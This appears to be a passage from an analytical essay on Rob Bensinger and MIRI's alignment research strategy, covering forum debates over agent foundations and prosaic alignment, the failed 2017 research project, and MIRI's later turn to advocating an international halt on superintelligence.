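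He also thought MIRI's attitude had done damage. He had mentored three people who believed they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute anything, and he had heard from machine learning researchers who were put off by MIRI's "contempt" for experiments. He compared the situation to a world in which the founders of cancer research had decided that biological experiments could not lead to a cure and that only a very advanced mathematical model of every process in the body would work. They then found the model too hard to build and declared cancer incurable.

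adamShimi later apologized for the tone of these comments, which he called "needlessly aggressive, status-focused and uncharitable". He had read Yudkowsky as accusing researchers of consciously faking their work, and he no longer thought Yudkowsky had meant that. He also withdrew his attack on MIRI's research as a weird ad hominem. But he wrote that the underlying issues still mattered a lot to him, and he pointed readers to other people's comments that he thought discussed them better.

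Bensinger replied that MIRI doubted mainstream work on aligning machine learning systems but did not dismiss experiments. By his account, MIRI had spent the previous four years mainly on experimental work. He rejected several choices as false, such as having to either do prosaic alignment or ignore deep learning. Yudkowsky's real objection, as he understood it, was that the field put too much effort into applying external pressure to black boxes and too little into opening them. This was why Yudkowsky thought relatively well of Chris Olah, who works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks.

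Bensinger also said that adamShimi was arguing about how different kinds of research ranked, while Yudkowsky was claiming that none of them, including MIRI's own work, had done much to solve the problem. The two men did not differ much on the ranking. When adamShimi named researchers whose work he found promising, Bensinger pointed out that MIRI employed one of them, Evan Hubinger, and paid another, Stuart Armstrong, and that Yudkowsky had asked him to publicize a post by a third, John Wentworth.

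Rohin Shah then told Bensinger that Bensinger was not "modeling what MIRI looks like from the outside very well". Shah said that nearly all of MIRI's visible work was on decision theory and logic. MIRI once had an agenda about machine learning systems, but had given it low priority, and the people working on it had left. Shah knew almost nothing about the newer, private research except that it involved programmers who used the language Haskell. Yudkowsky, meanwhile, often said that people doing machine learning work were pursuing dead ends. Shah did not particularly agree with adamShimi, but he was not surprised that someone could honestly believe what adamShimi had written.

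Bensinger conceded that MIRI was "super not into most ML alignment work" and that it had once put almost all its research effort into work like HRAD. He called adamShimi's impression understandable and disavowed anything he had written that suggested otherwise. After another commenter argued that MIRI was responsible for making itself understood, Bensinger agreed and apologized to adamShimi for assuming that he had been exaggerating.

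Shah's point is strong because MIRI had kept its experiments private. Bensinger could point to four years of them, but outsiders had no way to count them or judge their quality. The distinction still holds. The commenter who had pressed him about clarity suggested testing it by asking how MIRI would react if other researchers ran different experiments. adamShimi's account implied that MIRI would dismiss those as well, while Bensinger's implied that it would welcome many of them. Yudkowsky's interest in a project at the safety lab Redwood Research gives Bensinger's account some support. The project trained a concept of nonviolence into a model, and Yudkowsky wanted to know what the model had really learned instead.

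No one in the thread gave the argument that adamShimi most wanted, a good reason to think prosaic alignment could not work. Wentworth said much of Yudkowsky's thinking was in the Sequences, a long series of essays, but when adamShimi asked for specific passages, Wentworth granted that the essays contain no critique of prosaic alignment as such. Bensinger described the transcript as a preface and said MIRI next planned to explain why it thought alignment was hard.

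### How much can current systems teach?

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thought Bensinger's distinction hid a real disagreement about experiments. He predicted that Bensinger and Yudkowsky would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than he did. Bensinger made the same prediction, though he suspected some of the gap came from MIRI's pessimism about all alignment research.

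Bensinger said MIRI trusted careful reasoning from first principles more than most researchers did, so it was often confident of a result before anyone ran the experiment. It also put less weight on trends. He said MIRI thought of AGI as "a weird specific sort of AI" rather than existing AI with more of everything, and believed that a lack of insights was holding it back more than a lack of hardware. MIRI also thought alignment was mostly about understanding the inner workings of the first AGI systems, which most machine learning experiments did not try to do.

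Steinhardt answered with the example of a disagreement among researchers over whether larger models would do better or worse on data unlike their training data. He had bet on worse and was wrong. He concluded that neural networks generalize more than he had thought, and the result also raised the question of when the trend would reverse. Yudkowsky replied that he would have learned nothing about the main problem from either answer. He said that an AGI's abilities will generalize well more or less by definition, and he feared that its alignment would generalize less well.

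Bensinger had predicted almost exactly this, writing that when Yudkowsky could not foresee the outcome of an experiment, he would usually call the experiment irrelevant to AGI. That position is hard to change by experiment, because MIRI has already dismissed most of the results that would surprise it. Steinhardt's example also has a weakness, because it concerns what models can do, while Yudkowsky was worried about what they would try to do.

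They also disagreed about where insights come from. Steinhardt argued that people find them much faster when they have enough hardware to try many things easily. Progress since 2021 supports his view, because companies have made their systems far more general by enlarging and refining neural networks, without the new foundations that MIRI was looking for. This weakens Bensinger's reason for discounting trends in capability, but it doesn't show whether alignment will keep up with capability.

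### Alignment as a machine learning problem

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, made the same charge in 2023. He was "really, really skeptical" that abstract work on decision theory, by MIRI or similar independent researchers, would be enough. He expected alignment to be a machine learning problem that nobody could solve while "utterly disconnected from actual ML systems".

Bensinger does not appear to have answered this version. His forum profile includes a June 2024 response to Aschenbrenner, but it is about a different essay, "Situational Awareness". Another commenter objected that Aschenbrenner's wording might mislead people into thinking MIRI had expected decision theory to work on deep learning systems. MIRI's earlier research had tried to develop new algorithms that would be easier to align. The commenter cited a 2019 talk in which Christiano attributed this view to MIRI and said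 it was not especially uncommon among academics.

That corrects the history, but it makes the research depend on a condition that MIRI did not control. An easier kind of AI protects people only if the leading developers build it, and they would have to give up a method that was already working commercially. Bensinger's case would depend less on that condition if the concepts also helped people understand neural networks. He clearly hoped for something like this, since he wanted developers to know what cognitive work a system was doing inside, but he did not show how an idea from agent foundations would help anyone find out.

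## What did Bensinger say about the program's limits as MIRI ran short of promising directions?

MIRI knew that its research would help only if developers chose a kind of AI that people could align. Bensinger later quoted a 2017 summary of MIRI's strategy in comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). In the summary, MIRI worked backward from a good long-run future. Somebody would first have to prevent AGI from causing a catastrophe, most likely with a limited AGI aligned well enough to carry out a few science and engineering tasks. Its developers would have to understand it thoroughly, so MIRI wanted to help them steer toward approaches that people could align.

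MIRI did not expect people to be able to align most kinds of AGI after the fact without delays of several years, so the research had to produce useful results before the leading developers settled on an approach. Whether it was worth continuing therefore depended heavily on MIRI's timelines, its estimates of how long it would be until AGI.

### The project MIRI began in 2017

MIRI focused mainly on agent foundations from 2013. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to new research directions that involved much more engineering. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists three: looking for new low-level foundations for optimization, working out parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition", and experimenting with some specific alignment problems.

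The discussion under Bensinger's 2018 link to the announcement includes long extracts from MIRI's reasons for keeping most of this work private. MIRI said deconfusion research could unexpectedly lead to ideas that make AI more capable, and researchers who knew this were avoiding whole areas of thought. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. One commenter planning a dissertation on related problems understood the policy but thought it would be frustrating to spend years rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

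In December 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. He and Yudkowsky gave up partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

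Here MIRI first said publicly that it lacked a direction it believed in. Soares described the institute as regrouping and "searching for plans that we believe may yet have a shot at working". Some staff left and others tried to rescue the project. MIRI thought it might become a home for many different approaches, or commit to a new one if it found one good enough. It was no more hopeful about the approaches popular elsewhere. MIRI does not seem to have been short of money. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and held no winter fundraiser, partly because it had already received strong support. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put the news more mildly, saying that the institute had made less concrete progress than it expected and was scaling the work back.

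The project that had largely failed was separate from agent foundations, although the two are easy to confuse. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents so that the line between agent and environment depends on how one divides up the situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can hold. Both address problems that Emmy the robot has and Alexei doesn't.

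Bensinger tried to distinguish the two projects. The LessWrong question *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations* began from the premise that MIRI had apparently given up on its main approach to understanding agency. The person who asked it later reworded the question because "agent foundations" was ambiguous, and pointed readers to Bensinger's comment on the agent foundations work MIRI was still doing.

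### "Not enough time"

In August 2021, Bensinger told adamShimi that, from his perspective, the biggest reason MIRI had moved away from agent foundations was shortening timelines. MIRI still thought further work would be useful, but it now thought it more likely that there would not be enough time to finish the core of the agenda, and it wanted to put a lot of effort into other problems as well. adamShimi agreed and said this was a common view outside MIRI.

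Shorter timelines are a good reason to spend less on a slow research program, but a weaker reason to look for new foundations outside mainstream machine learning, as MIRI did instead. If AGI was getting closer because neural networks were improving, a new foundation would have to work and also catch up with them. Bensinger's view that prosaic alignment was doomed would explain the choice, but that explanation depends on his pessimism at least as much as on shorter timelines. He did not say why he leaned less toward novel kinds of AI than he had in 2015.

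In December 2021, Bensinger posted *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment*. By then, some critics believed that MIRI had made little progress and then declared the whole field hopeless. One of them asked in the comments whether Bensinger was ignoring existing work on value learning and deep learning safety, and argued that MIRI had made a large bet against deep learning and lost.

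Bensinger answered that he had not mentioned deep learning. He argued that people had spent very few hours on alignment research, compared with what humanity could do and with how important and difficult the problem probably was. He said that even someone pessimistic about every MIRI-like direction should not be confident that no "out-of-left-field" direction would work. This is a fair reply to the charge that he thought the field was hopeless, since he was arguing the opposite. He did not say whether MIRI had lost its bet.

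### "Death With Dignity" and the admission of failure

In April 2022, Yudkowsky made the charge of hopelessness much easier to believe by publishing an essay that he presented as MIRI's new "Death With Dignity" strategy. He argued that humanity was very unlikely to survive AGI, and that people should aim to improve its chances a little without counting on success. The essay appeared around April Fools' Day, and readers disagreed about how seriously to take it. Nearly two years later, one commenter on a MIRI strategy post still called it a fake strategy update, while another thought it was needlessly confusing but not dishonest.

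That month, Bensinger wrote that MIRI now thought a good outcome was more likely if the wider community had much more candid conversations and produced more people who thought very clearly about the problem. He repeated this in his comments on Yudkowsky's post, which MIRI published at the end of May. MIRI was sharing more of its thinking because it was less confident about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares also had more time to write, because they were no longer focusing on alignment research.

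When a reader asked whether to find this encouraging or discouraging, Bensinger replied, "Discouraged." He explained that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they did not know of a new direction promising enough to work on themselves or to make MIRI's focus. He was reporting his colleagues' view, and he noted in a later comment that they had not reviewed what he wrote.

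Bensinger himself still thought that trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing anyone could do. He wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of angles, and then much of the field could move to whichever had worked best. He preferred long shots that would really help if they succeeded, and thought nearly everyone working full-time on the problem was doing the opposite, for instance by assuming that the first powerful systems would be safe by default. When another reader suggested that MIRI hire more researchers, he said it was short of people with promising new ideas and of executives who could run large projects mostly on their own.

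He also explained what "failed" meant. As he understood Yudkowsky and Soares, they thought the research was bearing fruit, but that the fruit was "being borne too slowly" for MIRI's work to be part of what would save humanity. Some MIRI researchers were still working on the older programs or similar ones.

The commenter Mitchell Porter suggested instead that MIRI had gone wrong by working on a general theory of alignment rather than on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that does what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Bensinger disagreed because he considered CEV far harder than getting an AGI to do one limited task safely, such as putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. He wrote that MIRI would be in even worse shape if it had gone straight for CEV, and that the problem was that timelines looked short.

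Bensinger admitted in 2021 that MIRI had explained the research badly, and in 2022 he reported that its leaders had found it too slow. He did not say it was the wrong work. In the exchange with Porter, he still described logical induction (MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements) and MIRI's decision theory as possible steps toward understanding general-purpose problem-solving. Soares had come closer to saying it was the wrong work in 2020, when he named a flaw in the underlying theory as one possible reason the 2017 project failed.

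Bensinger convincingly answers Porter, who wanted MIRI to attempt something more ambitious. But most of the critics wanted it to work on neural networks, and the difficulty of CEV does not affect whether they were right. It is hard to tell slow research from misguided research when neither has produced much by the deadline. An estimate of how long the core of agent foundations would have taken might have helped, but Bensinger did not give one.

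Kosoy raised another possible limit in the same discussion. She hoped that researchers could work out alignment in simplified settings before anyone knew how to build AGI, then transfer the method to real systems. But if those systems used deep learning, people might not know where the theory applied, because they did not understand what deep learning was doing. She thought it plausible that they would understand it well enough before AGI arrived. If they don't, more time for the theory alone will not be enough.

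### MIRI puts policy first

MIRI settled on a new strategy in 2023 and described it in its 2024 mission and strategy update. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, followed by public communication to support that aim, and then research. MIRI wrote that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI. The public and policymakers had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but it considered every other plan it knew of worse.

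One MIRI researcher dissented in the update, arguing that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulators. A reader predicted in the comments that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

MIRI said in the update that it was expanding its research team. In an April newsletter, MIRI (2024) again said that it was continuing to support various technical research programs. But in June, it announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would be "parting ways" with MIRI at the end of the month to work independently. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. He had spent much of his research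 time in the first half of the year on the process that led to the decision, and by August he had been unemployed for a little over a month.

Bensinger does not appear to have commented publicly on the team's departure. The newsletter that announced the departure also summarized his latest argument, that the United States should lead an international alliance to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expected the United States to race to build it.

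In a comment defending this proposal, Bensinger argued that Aschenbrenner's plan needed major scientific breakthroughs very quickly, in a field that had not been "particularly productive or fast". Slow progress had already led MIRI to turn away from its own research, and it was now a reason not to rely on anyone else's either. He compared the plan to having a government bureaucracy open a thirty-digit combination lock that required inventing several new fields to open. A ban, he said, asked governments to lean hard toward "no" on a yes-or-no question, and governments ban things all the time.

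The comparison is a little too favorable to the ban. Governments would have to agree on what to prohibit, detect violations and keep enforcing the rules for many years, and none of these is a simple yes-or-no matter. Bensinger acknowledged part of this in 2026, when a critic called his argument from past bans too glib. He agreed that it would be if he were claiming a ban on superintelligence was easy, but he meant it as a corrective for people who dismissed the possibility. He thought the right conclusion was "this seems hard but maybe doable".

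### His position in 2025 and 2026

Most of Bensinger's recent writing is about this case for a halt. In 2025 he posted "The Problem", which he wrote with MIRI colleagues. It introduces the argument that smarter-than-human AI threatens everyone's survival and that governments should stop its development. Later that year he replied to the philosopher William MacAskill's criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

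MacAskill's review contained a possible answer to the shortage of time. He argued that people could align or control a system slightly weaker than AGI, use it to help align a somewhat stronger one, and so on, with potentially vast amounts of AI labor going into the research. Bensinger took this as a proposal to advance AI as fast as possible and objected to the racing, but he did not say whether AI labor could finish the sort of work MIRI had found too slow.

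Buck Shlegeris told Bensinger that he had misread MacAskill's review. As Shlegeris understood it, MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at around 5%, considered that risk far too high, and thought the companies were reckless. Bensinger accepted that he had been overconfident in his interpretation and wished he had asked MacAskill which of several positions he held instead of guessing. He still believed the review would leave most readers worse informed. He and Shlegeris agreed that much weaker claims than the book's mattered most for decisions, such as the claim that the situation is dangerous enough for governments to want the option of slowing AI down.

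Bensinger's other main theme in 2026 was candor. He argued that Anthropic and some people around Open Philanthropy made the danger sound more ordinary than they believed it was. He wanted to judge a company by its average statement, giving more weight to the ones it publicized most, and by whether someone new to the subject would come away understanding the danger. He did not think it was enough for the chief executive to mention a high risk when an interviewer asked. He added that a company could meet his standard and still believe it had a chance of aligning superintelligence.

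MIRI has been trying to reach that kind of reader too. Its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news commentary that also covers jobs, privacy and robots, in the hope that people interested in those subjects will go on to read about the long-term risks.

Bensinger asks for candor about the danger, but he has never extended this to every technical idea. In the same 2026 comments, he wrote that MIRI had long been extremely cautious about saying anything that might bring AGI closer. He called this one of the most annoying constraints on everything he had written there. He said MIRI accepted it because it took the responsibility seriously, not because its staff thought they were "geniuses sitting on a trove of capabilities insights".
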